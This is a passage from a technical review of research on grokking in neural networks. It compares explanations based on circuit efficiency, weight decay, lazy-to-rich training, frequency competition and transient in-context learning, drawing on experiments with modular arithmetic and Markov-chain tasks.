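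Both circuits can grow stronger at the same time, rather than strength simply moving from one to the other. In a randomly chosen grokking run, the parameter norm peaked by step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the norm fell while both circuits' logits for the right answer rose. Training apparently made both circuits more efficient, perhaps by removing weights that neither needed. Held-out loss began to fall only at around step 3,500. The method for separating the circuits tends to attribute some of the memorising circuit's logits to the generalising circuit, so the logits measured for each are approximate. The theory does not explain why the delay before generalisation grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks.

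### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is essential to the theory, but some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking without always preventing it, but they did not test the idea.

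Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) present a direct challenge in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its parameter norm increased. They saw the same when a network had to learn a quadratic function.

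Without a penalty, the logits can grow along with the weights, so a rising norm alone does not refute the efficiency theory. This could explain why the networks of Prieto and colleagues also generalised while their norm rose. The explanation is less convincing for the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained with squared error, the squared difference between each output and a fixed target. Once such a network nearly fits its training data, training no longer pushes its outputs on those data to keep growing. A rising norm then suggests that the network is moving towards a solution that needs a larger norm, the opposite of what the theory describes.

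Researchers disagree about whether grokking can occur without weight decay in regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of choosing among answers. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, to the best of their knowledge, it cannot, but the quadratic task of Kumar and colleagues appears to be a counterexample. Part of the disagreement may be about how completely a network must fit its training data before later improvement counts as grokking. Without weight decay, plain gradient descent stops when the squared error on the training data is exactly zero, so a network can keep improving only while some training error remains. On the quadratic task, the training loss was low but not zero when the network began to generalise.

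Prieto and colleagues use rounding errors to explain why many networks without weight decay stop learning before they generalise. This doesn't explain why the generalising circuit wins when learning continues, so it is compatible with the efficiency theory. But it complicates the evidence for that theory, because weight decay also keeps logits small enough to avoid the rounding problem. If a network groks only with weight decay, the cause could be efficiency, rounding or both.

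### Lazy and rich training

Kumar and colleagues propose that grokking happens when a network moves from "lazy" to "rich" training. A lazy network fits its data while its weights stay close to their starting values w₀. For an input x, its output is then roughly

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a set of features fixed by the random starting weights, and training only adjusts how the network combines them. This can be enough to fit the training data, but the network will generalise poorly if the random features do not suit the task. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

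In the quadratic task, each input is a list of d numbers, and the target depends on the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. A lazy network needs on the order of d² examples to generalise, but a network that learns the hidden direction needs only on the order of d. Grokking can occur when the number of examples is between these two amounts. In one run, held-out error first rose because the network was fitting a linear function that is not part of the target. The error fell after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, once the weights began to line up with the hidden direction.

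To control laziness, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights change the output a lot, so the network fits the data before its features have changed. Reducing the constant eliminated the delay on images of handwritten digits and nearly eliminated it in a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues, trained on modular addition with cross-entropy. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models of training, accordingly treats grokking as a result of poorly chosen starting conditions. Its remedies include smaller starting weights and larger target values.

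These experiments are easier to reconcile with the efficiency theory than the rising norms are. Multiplying the output by a constant makes every circuit more efficient by the same factor, so the most efficient circuit stays the same, but it changes how soon the network learns useful features. Lazy training could therefore explain why the generalising circuit forms slowly, while efficiency decides which circuit wins. Varma and colleagues interpret earlier work on large starting weights this way, although they expected slow learning in arithmetic tasks to have a different cause. The transformer result suggests that lazy training can control the delay in arithmetic tasks too.

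The two accounts differ over whether there are separate circuits. For Kumar and colleagues, the memorising solution is the network's early lazy fit, which changes into a generalising solution as the features improve. No second circuit has to grow alongside it and displace it. But this account doesn't obviously explain ungrokking, since a network that has already learned good features should be able to keep them when some of its training examples are removed.

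Weight decay could explain why the generalising circuit overtakes the memorising one. Boursier and colleagues describe a proof by Lyu and colleagues (2023) that certain networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay move from a lazy solution to a rich one. Lyu and colleagues also found that the change tends to come much later and less sharply without weight decay.

### Shrinking the weights of a network that already fits

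Several researchers explain grokking as a search for the smallest weights that fit the training data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a two-weight model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that has to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), gradient descent quickly reaches about (0, 2), which fits the example but ignores the first number. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line of perfect solutions to the one with the smallest norm, (1, 1), which lets the model add any two numbers.

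The norm falls from 2 to about 1.41 while the training loss stays close to zero. Smaller weight decay makes this second stage slower. This is a small example of grokking in which the same two weights change gradually from one solution into another, and the model contains no memorising circuit that could compete with a generalising one.

Musat and, independently, Boursier and colleagues proved that larger networks behave this way when weight decay is very small. Training first reaches a solution that fits the data, then moves through the set of such solutions in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. According to Boursier and colleagues, the second stage begins after a time of about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the wait.

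Their theorem concerns only the weights and does not guarantee better performance on new examples, which depends on whether the task has a generalising solution with a small norm. Boursier and colleagues tested a task that has one, in which the network fills in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The full table was a combination of three simple patterns. The network first fitted the known entries with many patterns. Much later, all but three of them faded, and the network recovered the missing entries.

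Musat also tested the idea on modular addition. In small networks, the updates matched the predicted direction most closely during grokking. In a simulation of addition modulo 37, Musat recalculated the output layer after every step to keep training loss at exactly zero. Held-out accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. The simulated network also arranged the numbers in circles, as the trigonometric algorithm requires.

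This account is closely related to the efficiency theory because, if a network's outputs on the training data are fixed, the solution with the smallest norm is also the most efficient. The account can also explain ungrokking. Removing training examples leaves more ways to fit the ones that remain, and some of these may memorise them with a smaller norm than implementing the rule requires. When weight decay is very small, its exact strength affects how fast the weights move but not which solution has the smallest norm. This matches the finding that the ungrokking transition does not depend on weight decay.

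Competition between circuits may therefore usefully describe how the norm falls in some networks, but grokking does not require it. However, the proofs cover only squared error or similar losses, whereas most grokking experiments use cross-entropy, for which no finite weights give exactly zero loss. They also cannot explain networks that generalise without weight decay while their norm rises. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal link between the norm and delayed generalisation remains unclear.

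### When memorising helps the generalising circuit

Memorising may sometimes help the generalising circuit form. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) analyses networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error. At first, the hidden layer's gradient is mostly noise. Meanwhile, the output layer memorises the training data by fitting it with the hidden layer's random features. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the remaining error gives the hidden layer a gradient that carries information about the right answers.

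Each hidden neuron then changes independently to increase a quantity that Tian calls energy, which measures how strongly the neuron's activity is related to the right answer. The peaks of this energy are the features a neuron can learn. Tian proves that, for addition with an odd modulus and neurons that square their input, every peak is a wave of a single frequency. These waves are the components of the trigonometric algorithm. Later the neurons begin to interact, which pushes similar neurons apart and directs learning towards frequencies that are still missing.

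The shape of the landscape depends on the training data. For a modulus M, the number of examples needed to preserve the useful peaks grows roughly as M log M, while the full table has M² entries. Experiments with different moduli followed this pattern. With too few examples, the peaks can correspond to memorising. Tian attributes ungrokking to the change in the landscape when a trained network continues training on a much smaller set.

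Tian presents this as a mathematical foundation for the efficiency theory, and the two agree on several points. For M = 113, for instance, 224 neurons are enough to represent the rule, compared with 12,769 if each neuron memorises one pair. This comparison measures efficiency by the number of neurons, whereas the efficiency theory uses parameter norm.

Varma and colleagues and Tian also give weight decay different roles. Varma and colleagues argue that it penalises the memorising circuit more heavily, while Tian argues that it preserves some error after memorisation, so the hidden layer still receives a gradient it can learn from. In Tian's experiments on addition modulo 71, networks with slight weight decay grokked and those without it did not, which is consistent with either role. Kumar and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. Tian suggests that this happened because plain gradient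 descent fits the data slowly enough for the hidden layer to learn before the error disappears.

Tian's results also show that efficiency and the amount of data do not always determine whether a network generalises or memorises. When trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 127, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned the rule, but those with a rate of 0.005 memorised. Near the boundary, generalising and memorising peaks can coexist. Small steps keep a network near a generalising peak, whereas large steps can carry it to a higher memorising peak.

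### A delay with no memorising solution

Another account, from Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the delay to a loss barrier. They study three-layer linear networks, which can only multiply their input by a matrix, on a task with two features to learn. With a suitable weight penalty, a network that has learned only one feature can become trapped, because its loss must rise before it can learn the other. It escapes through the random variation from calculating each update on a small batch of examples.

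A network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, with no grokking. When Ersoy and Wiesner started the network in the trapped state, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then suddenly escaped. When it began with neither feature, the total delay was more than 10,000 epochs. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as the physics of escape by random motion predicts.

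Ersoy and Wiesner also produced a gap between training and held-out error by training on only 25 examples. Held-out error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. A linear network cannot memorise the noisy answers in this task, so the delay occurred without any memorising solution. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for grokking and that the term may cover several mechanisms.

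The result shows that a late, sudden improvement is not enough to prove that circuits competed. The result is weaker as an explanation of grokking in modular addition. The long delays appeared only when the researchers placed the network in a trap, and in the 25-example experiment the training error could never reach zero. They list a batch size of 64 for that experiment, which is more than the number of examples, so it is unclear how much random variation there was to help the network escape the trap. Varma and colleagues used the entire training set for every update, which removes this source of randomness, and their networks still grokked.

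Barriers could still help explain why the critical dataset size depends on the starting point. If a barrier separates memorising from generalising solutions, a network that begins on one side may stay there even when the other side has a lower loss. That would fit the finding that networks that had already learned the rule retained it with less than half the data that randomly initialised networks needed to learn it.

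## What decides which solution is learned first?

The efficiency theory explains how a generalising circuit can overtake a memorising one, but it assumes that the network memorises first. Some networks generalise as soon as they fit their training data. Others could learn several solutions that all generalise, so held-out accuracy can't explain which one they learn. In both cases, much depends on how fast each solution grows.

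### Timing memorisation and generalisation

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, timed memorisation and generalisation separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime p. They measured generalisation time as the number of epochs until a network answered 99% of the held-out pairs correctly. To measure memorisation time, they trained networks on the same number of examples with random answers and counted the epochs until a network had learned 99% of them.

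They also estimated how much a network can store. A random answer chosen from V possibilities carries log₂ V bits of information. If the network gives that answer probability q, it has stored log₂ V + log₂ q bits about it, which is zero for a blind guess (q = 1/V) and log₂ V for certainty (q = 1). A network's capacity is the largest total it reaches on random answers, which they estimated at about 0.785 bits per weight.

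For p = 113, half of the division table is 6,328 examples. Each answer carries about 6.85 bits, because the network chooses among 113 numbers and two extra symbols. The examples therefore hold about 43,300 bits in total, and a network needs roughly 55,000 weights to memorise them.

Memorisation time depended mainly on the fraction of its capacity that a network had to fill, f. Over the range that Song and Ye measured, from about 0.02 to 0.51, it was close to

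memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

A network takes about 37 epochs to memorise data that fills a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 to memorise data that fills half. A network can therefore have enough capacity to memorise its data and still take a long time to do it.

The smallest networks could not learn the task, and large ones grokked. In between, Song and Ye found networks that generalised with no delay. Many of them had more than enough capacity to memorise the training data, but they generalised first because finding the rule took less time than memorising.

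Song and Ye then fitted a formula for each time to runs with ten primes from 97 to 139. With P for the number of weights, the formulas are

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5 f)

generalisation time ≈ 802,000,000 × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

The numbers in the memorisation formula differ from the earlier ones because the fit uses different runs. For p = 113, the formulas give these times:

| Weights | Memorisation time (epochs) | Generalisation time (epochs) | Faster process |
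|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 2,800 | 210 | Generalisation |
| 250,000 | 90 | 97 | Almost equal |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 | Memorisation |
| 5,000,000 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Equal |

As networks grow, memorisation time first falls much faster than generalisation time, then levels off at about three epochs while generalisation time keeps falling. The two curves therefore cross twice, and a network should grok only if its size lies between the crossings.

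The lower crossing is a good but inexact guide to where grokking begins. Song and Ye defined the onset of grokking as the smallest size at which all ten seeds generalised late. Across the ten primes, this size and the measured crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began about 32% below the crossing. One possible reason is that networks fit real answers sooner than random ones, because a partly learned rule already helps. The gap also changed with the training settings, so the crossing can't predict the onset size for a new set-up without further measurements. Tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive.

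A larger prime means a larger table, which slows memorisation and brings the two crossings closer together. According to the formulas, they meet at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), where a network with about 1.8 million weights would need about nine epochs for either process. Above that limit, no network of any size should grok consistently, although it could still generalise without a consistent delay. Song and Ye's tests of larger primes fit the predicted trend but matched the limit only roughly. They found no consistent grokking at 193, 197 or 199, but five cases at 173, 181 and 191.

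### Model size and the amount of data

Model size also affects which circuit wins in the end. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Larger networks could memorise more random answers and needed fewer examples to generalise, about 3,000 pairs at width 64 compared with 4,000 at width 32. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a fall in the critical dataset size, though they inferred it from held-out accuracy and did not measure each circuit's efficiency.

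Comparing the size of the training set with these two limits gives four regimes:

| Regime | Training set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Too large to memorise | The network memorises part of the data, then begins to generalise |
| Ungrokking | Small enough to memorise, below the critical size | The network memorises and does not generalise |
| Semi-grokking | Near the critical size | Held-out accuracy rises late and only partway |
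| Grokking | Small enough to memorise, above the critical size | The network memorises everything, then generalises |

Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalised, whereas Varma and colleagues used it for networks that lost a rule they had learned.

In progression, the generalising circuit grows because the memorising circuit cannot fit all the data, so learning the rule still lowers the training loss. The parameter norm usually rises during progression, while it tends to fall during grokking. Progression did not occur with some random seeds.

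With little data, a larger network can do worse on held-out examples than a smaller one. A very small network has to learn some of the rule because it can't memorise everything. A somewhat larger one can memorise the whole set and stops there, and a still larger one groks. Held-out accuracy therefore rises, falls and rises again as the network grows, a pattern known as double descent. Huang and colleagues also trained networks on addition together with a second task that could only be memorised. A network then had to be about 1,570 times as large before it generalised on addition.

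Song and Ye saw some networks generalise at once even though they had enough capacity to memorise, which does not fit the grokking regime. The amount of data may explain this, because a larger set takes longer to memorise. Song and Ye used 6,328 pairs, while Huang and colleagues used 2,000 to 4,000 for the same prime in their grokking experiments.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared the effect of size with those of data and training settings. The study covered 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. For these, the time until held-out accuracy passed 95% roughly followed

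T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data made a network generalise about four times sooner. Doubling the weight decay made it about 1.6 times faster, doubling the learning rate 1.4 times and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T.

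Song and Ye found a much stronger effect of size than Kataria did. In their formula, doubling the number of weights cuts generalisation time by about 54%. Converting Kataria's widths to weights, over a range of roughly 100,000 to 960,000 weights, gives a cut of only about 11%. The two studies used different architectures, and Kataria tried only three widths, so neither figure establishes a general law.

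Kataria also reports a sharp boundary in weight decay. Nearly all runs with a weight decay of 1.0 or more generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below about 1.0 the memorising solution becomes stable, so a network cannot leave it. But many networks with weaker weight decay did leave it, and others may have needed more than 150,000 steps to do so. The results fit the efficiency theory equally well, since in that theory weight decay changes how long the takeover lasts, not which circuit is more efficient.

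### Competition among frequencies

Even if a network is certain to learn the trigonometric algorithm, it can use many different frequencies. Addition modulo 113 offers 56, and the few that a network learns vary from seed to seed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the starting weights determine which frequencies win.

The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds the weights for the two input numbers, squares the sum and passes the result to the logits. Any list of random weights is a sum of waves, so every neuron starts with a little of every frequency. For frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p, the neuron's weight for input number j contains the wave α cos(ωj + φ), and its weight for answer j contains β cos(ωj + ψ). α and β are the sizes of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, which set where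 each wave peaks.

Squaring doubles the input phase. For inputs a and b, it produces a term in cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ), and multiplying this by the output wave gives answer c a logit that contains

cos(ω(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ)

This term is largest at the right answer when 2φ = ψ. He et al. therefore track the misalignment δ = 2φ − ψ. At δ = 180°, the term lowers the right answer's logit by as much as it raises it at δ = 0°.

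While all weights are small, the sizes and the misalignment change at these rates:

- rate of change of α ≈ 2p × αβ cos δ
- rate of change of β ≈ p × α² cos δ
- rate of change of δ ≈ −p × (4β + α²/β) sin δ

Each wave grows faster when the waves are already large, so a small lead widens. Poor alignment makes cos δ small, and if the misalignment exceeds 90°, cos δ is negative and both waves shrink at first. Under the third equation, the phases move towards alignment, and they do so faster when the waves are larger.

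Suppose that one neuron contains four frequencies, each with α = β at the start. Solving the equations until the first frequency has grown tenfold gives:

| Frequency | Starting size | Starting misalignment | Output size β at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0° | 0.100 |
| B | 0.008 | 0° | 0.025 |
| C | 0.010 | 60° | 0.049 |
| D | 0.010 | 120° | 0.016 |

A starts 25% larger than B but ends four times as large as B. C's growth is delayed while its phases turn, and D shrinks before it grows. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably dominate the neuron.

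In these equations, no frequency affects another, so a frequency loses only by growing more slowly. This independence holds only while the network's output is so weak that it gives every answer nearly the same probability. In a later experiment on three quarters of the table for addition modulo 23, He and colleagues found that weight decay removed the slower frequencies after the network had fitted its training data. During the fitting, the network had learned the pairs that appeared in its training data in both orders by step 1,000, but its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order had dropped to zero, and it learned those later.

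When the starting weights are of ordinary size, rivals do affect one another. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a different task, in which the answer depends on a few hidden directions in a random input. The network first fits the average answer. The total squared size of its weights then stays nearly constant, so neurons that point in useful directions can grow only as others shrink. The proof requires a slight change to the training method, but ordinary gradient descent behaved similarly in a simulation.

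### Which frequencies survive

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the starting weights predict which frequencies win when all neurons receive the numbers through one shared embedding. Each frequency corresponds to a circle in the embedding, with the numbers arranged around it. Usually three to five circles survived training, while the rest shrank to almost nothing.

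To isolate the effect of the embedding, Ding and colleagues did 50 training runs from each of ten starting embeddings, varying the network's other weights and the training data. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the strength of one frequency by hand. It nearly always survived when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely did when they made it much weaker. This is good evidence that starting strength is a cause of survival.

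Frequencies that grew faster in the first few steps, or shrank less, also survived more often. A simple classifier using both early growth and starting strength predicted which frequencies would survive with 83.8% accuracy. But with p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, a classifier that always predicted failure would be 83 to 90% accurate. Unless the researchers balanced the two groups, the experiments with altered embeddings are much stronger evidence.

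A frequency's initial strength only partly determined whether it survived. In one test, Ding and colleagues initialized networks with two strong frequencies and all others close to zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes the network strengthened one of the near-zero frequencies instead of keeping the second strongest.

The network also needs several frequencies together to add accurately. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network could not add. With two, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. A set of linear equations described the growth of the circles well, and in these equations some pairs of frequencies sped up each other's growth while others slowed it. More circles survived when the embedding had more dimensions, which suggests that they compete partly for space.

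Space may also explain a difference from the networks of He and colleagues, whose 512 neurons together used all 11 available frequencies. Each neuron had its own input weights, so a frequency that lost in one neuron could win in another. If a frequency disappears from a shared embedding, no neuron can use it.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Architecture can determine which of two algorithms a network learns, even when both use the same frequencies. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, and the Pizza algorithm averages their positions on the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* examines what determines the choice, using one-layer transformers with an adjustable "attention rate". At a rate of 1, attention works normally, and at 0 it gives every position the same weight, whatever the input.

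Networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock. The change was fairly sharp, and it came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. All the networks in this comparison answered every held-out pair correctly, so neither algorithm was more accurate. The proposed explanation is that the Clock must multiply values from the two numbers, which attention does easily, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute. Widening a network strengthens its neuron layers more than its attention. The algorithm that suits the architecture plausibly wins by forming faster, but the experiments did not measure how quickly each one formed.

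A network can also combine methods. The Pizza algorithm does badly on numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, and networks compensate by using several circles. In one network, three circles gave 99.7% accuracy. The embedding contained three more circles that worked best on the pairs the first three handled poorly, but these gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own and contributed little to the final answers. Some networks seem to mix the two algorithms, using the Clock for some frequencies and the Pizza for others.

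Networks can also learn solutions other than Clock and Pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others also reached perfect accuracy, by methods that remain largely unexplained.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms may also be more alike than they appear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* shows that neurons in both respond to roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one Pizza network with p = 59, neurons at frequency 15 responded to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is about 3.9. Groups of neurons with different spacings together identify one answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. On this view, the architecture determines which of two versions of the same algorithm the network learns.

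### The choice of learning rule

The training method can also determine which solution the network learns. Sager and colleagues use "learning rule" to mean the method that computes a learning signal for each weight, together with the optimiser that turns these signals into updates. On addition modulo 31, every rule they tried could fit the training data, but some never led to generalisation.

Two of the rules that failed were feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own, and sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient. Networks trained with either rule stayed near zero held-out accuracy for 15,000 epochs.

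Sager and colleagues investigated why by adding an extra push to the gradient, always at right angles to it. Networks still grokked if the push changed at random at every step or faded as the training loss fell. If it stayed the same throughout, they only memorised. The researchers' explanation is that weights can change in some directions without affecting the answers on the training data. Weight decay normally shrinks the weights in these directions once the network fits the data, but a constant push can keep them large. At the end of training, the norm of the weights in these directions averaged 5.3 to 8.5 for the kinds of push that allowed grokking and 26 to 135 for those that led only to memorisation. Among runs with the same kind of push, however, this norm did not predict the outcome.

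All the rules that grokked produced the trigonometric algorithm, but they spread it over different numbers of neurons, as in the earlier experiment with equal learning signals. Sager and colleagues trace this to weight decay, because a neuron stays in use if its learning signal is large compared with the decay acting on it. Of the eight optimisers they tried in place of Adam, seven left the algorithm concentrated, and only Nero, which adjusts the signal separately for each neuron, spread it over nearly the whole layer. When a concentrated network was switched to equal signals after grokking, the algorithm spread out within 300 epochs, so the difference was reversible in at least one direction.

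These networks have similar accuracy but respond differently to pruning and further training. The concentrated ones stayed above 90% accuracy until the researchers had removed 62% of their neurons, starting with those that had the smallest outgoing weights. The spread-out ones fell below that level after losing 20%, though they did better when the researchers removed neurons at random. When trained next on subtraction, the concentrated networks needed 640 epochs and the spread-out ones 1,540. New networks needed 1,410. Much of the concentrated networks' advantage came from neurons they had barely used for addition.

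### When the fastest pathway dominates

The neural race reduction of Saxe and colleagues gives a general reason why one solution can outrun another. In their simplified networks, pathways connect M inputs to M outputs, and a pathway may serve one of the M² routes or many. Let P be the number of routes that share a pathway's middle layer. Let B₁ be the strength of its outer layers and B₂ the strength of its middle layer. If training covers every route, they grow as follows:

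- rate of change of B₁ ∝ (√P / M²) × B₁B₂ × remaining error
- rate of change of B₂ ∝ (P / M²) × B₁² × remaining error

Suppose a network has ten inputs and ten outputs, which makes 100 routes between them. If a pathway that serves all 100 routes and a pathway that serves only one start with the same strengths, the shared pathway's middle layer learns 100 times as fast and its outer layers learn ten times as fast. In a network that contains both kinds, the shared pathway fits the data first and leaves the others little error to learn from.

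Apart from the alignment term, these equations have the same form as those of He and colleagues. Each layer's growth depends on the strength of the others, so small leads become large ones. These equations also include the remaining error, which all pathways share. He and colleagues could leave it out because they considered only the start of training, when the error has hardly changed. Once the error begins to fall, the leading pathway's progress slows the others, so pathways that had been growing independently start to compete.

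The shared pathway dominated reliably only when training covered about 40% of the routes or more and the starting weights were small. When training covered fewer routes, sharing gave too small an advantage, and the networks did badly on routes they had not practised. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with altered images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Networks with large starting weights still learned the trained routes, but they relied on their random initial connections and did not generalise to untrained routes.

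In this theory, a network learns the general solution faster than it memorises, whereas in grokking it memorises faster. This is probably because a grokking network has to build more of the general solution itself. Saxe and colleagues choose in advance which parts are active for each input, so a shared pathway is available from the first step. A network that learns modular addition has to develop its frequencies and align their phases, and before it has done so, its random features may already be good enough for memorising. The race equations also contain no weight penalty, so nothing in them would help a slower pathway catch up once the error is gone. In grokking, weight decay can help the slower circuit do this.

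## Can a generalising circuit win and later lose?

In grokking, a generalising circuit takes over from a memorising one. A network can also do the reverse, generalising for a long time and then starting to memorise, even though its training data and settings stay the same. (In ungrokking, by contrast, researchers cause the change by shrinking the training set.) The best-studied cases are transformers that learn to use examples in their input.

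### Learning from the input or from the weights

Suppose an input shows one unfamiliar letter labelled 0 and another labelled 1, then repeats the first letter without a label. A network can answer 0 by finding the matching letter and copying its label. This is in-context learning, which means solving a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. With in-weights learning, the network instead stores each letter's label in its weights during training and needs no examples. In-context learning is the generalising strategy in this task because it also works for new letters and labels, while in-weights learning is the memorising strategy.

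In-context learning is usually performed by an induction head, a circuit that combines attention heads in two layers. A head in the first layer records at each position the item just before it. A head in the second layer finds positions where the recorded item matches the current one, and copies the item at those positions. In the sequence A, B, C, A, the position of B carries a record of A, so the circuit predicts that B comes next.

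Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image. The 1,600 characters kept the same labels throughout training, and three of the eight labelled images always showed the character that the network had to label, so the network could answer correctly either by recalling a stored label or by copying one from the input. To separate these strategies, the researchers also tested the networks on inputs in which two characters were randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, which made stored labels useless.

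Accuracy on the test of in-context learning rose well above the 50% expected by chance, but the ability disappeared as training continued for up to 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same set-up showed no decline because they ended after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. Deeper networks did not retain the ability more reliably. Training on more characters slowed the decline, as did making some characters moderately more common than others.

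Weight decay had a larger effect. With a moderate penalty on all the weights, in-context learning no longer faded during the training tested. Penalising only the layers of neurons or only the image encoder also reduced the fading, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Singh and colleagues conclude that the in-context circuit has a smaller norm than the in-weights circuit, which would make it the more efficient one in Varma and colleagues' sense. Too strong a penalty brought the fading back, although in-weights learning did not take over.

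If the generalising circuit is more efficient, something else must favour memorising. In grokking, both circuits can fit the training data almost perfectly, so the weight penalty can determine which one wins. Singh and colleagues suspect that in their task the memorising circuit can reach a slightly lower loss. Attention always puts a little weight on examples that don't match, so copying a label never produces a completely certain prediction. They did not test this explanation, but in another task researchers can calculate the difference in loss.

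### Four strategies for predicting a Markov chain

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced a task based on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. With ten states, a table of 100 probabilities describes the whole chain. They drew K such tables at random and kept them fixed. They then trained a network to predict the next state in sequences from these K chains, and tested it on sequences from new chains. K measures the diversity of the training data.

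The most detailed study of this task is by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They used a two-layer transformer, ten states and sequences of up to 256 states. At almost every point in training, the network's predictions resembled one of four strategies:

| Strategy | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|
| Single-state generalising | Counts how often each state has appeared in the sequence |
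| Pair generalising | Counts how often each state has followed the current one |
| Single-state memorising | Identifies the training chain from the state counts, then uses that chain's stored table |
| Pair memorising | Identifies the training chain from pairs of neighbouring states, then uses that chain's stored table |

Suppose the current state is 3, and state 7 has followed it 11 of 20 times so far in the sequence. The pair-generalising strategy adds one to the count for each of the ten possible next states, to allow for small samples, and gives state 7 a probability of (11 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.4. The pair-memorising strategy compares the sequence with the stored tables. If one table gives a move from 3 to 7 a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, three such moves favour the first table by a factor of 125.

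Memorising works better on the training chains because choosing among known tables takes less evidence than estimating 100 probabilities. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 chains, an ideal pair memoriser comes close to its best performance after about 100 states. An ideal pair generaliser needs about 10,000 states to perform comparably, far more than any training sequence contained. The memoriser does badly on a new chain because none of its stored tables is right.

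To find the circuits behind the strategies, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. In both single-state strategies, the first attention layer computes the frequency of each state by averaging over the whole sequence. The generalising strategy turns these frequencies directly into a prediction, while the memorising one combines them with the current state to retrieve a stored table.

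The pair-generalising circuit is an induction head that averages over all the matches it finds. The pair-memorising circuit, which they call a task recognition head, works in three stages:

1. The first attention layer and the first layer of neurons encode each pair of neighbouring states.
2. The second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence into one list of numbers, the task vector.
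3. The second layer of neurons combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one.

The researchers tested this description by replacing the task vector for a sequence from one chain with the task vector from another. The network then predicted according to the second chain's table, which is good causal evidence for the description.

### A race sets the lower threshold

The networks began with single-state generalising for almost every value of K. With few chains, they then memorised, using single states at first and gradually moving to pairs. With more than about 94 chains, they switched abruptly to pair generalising.

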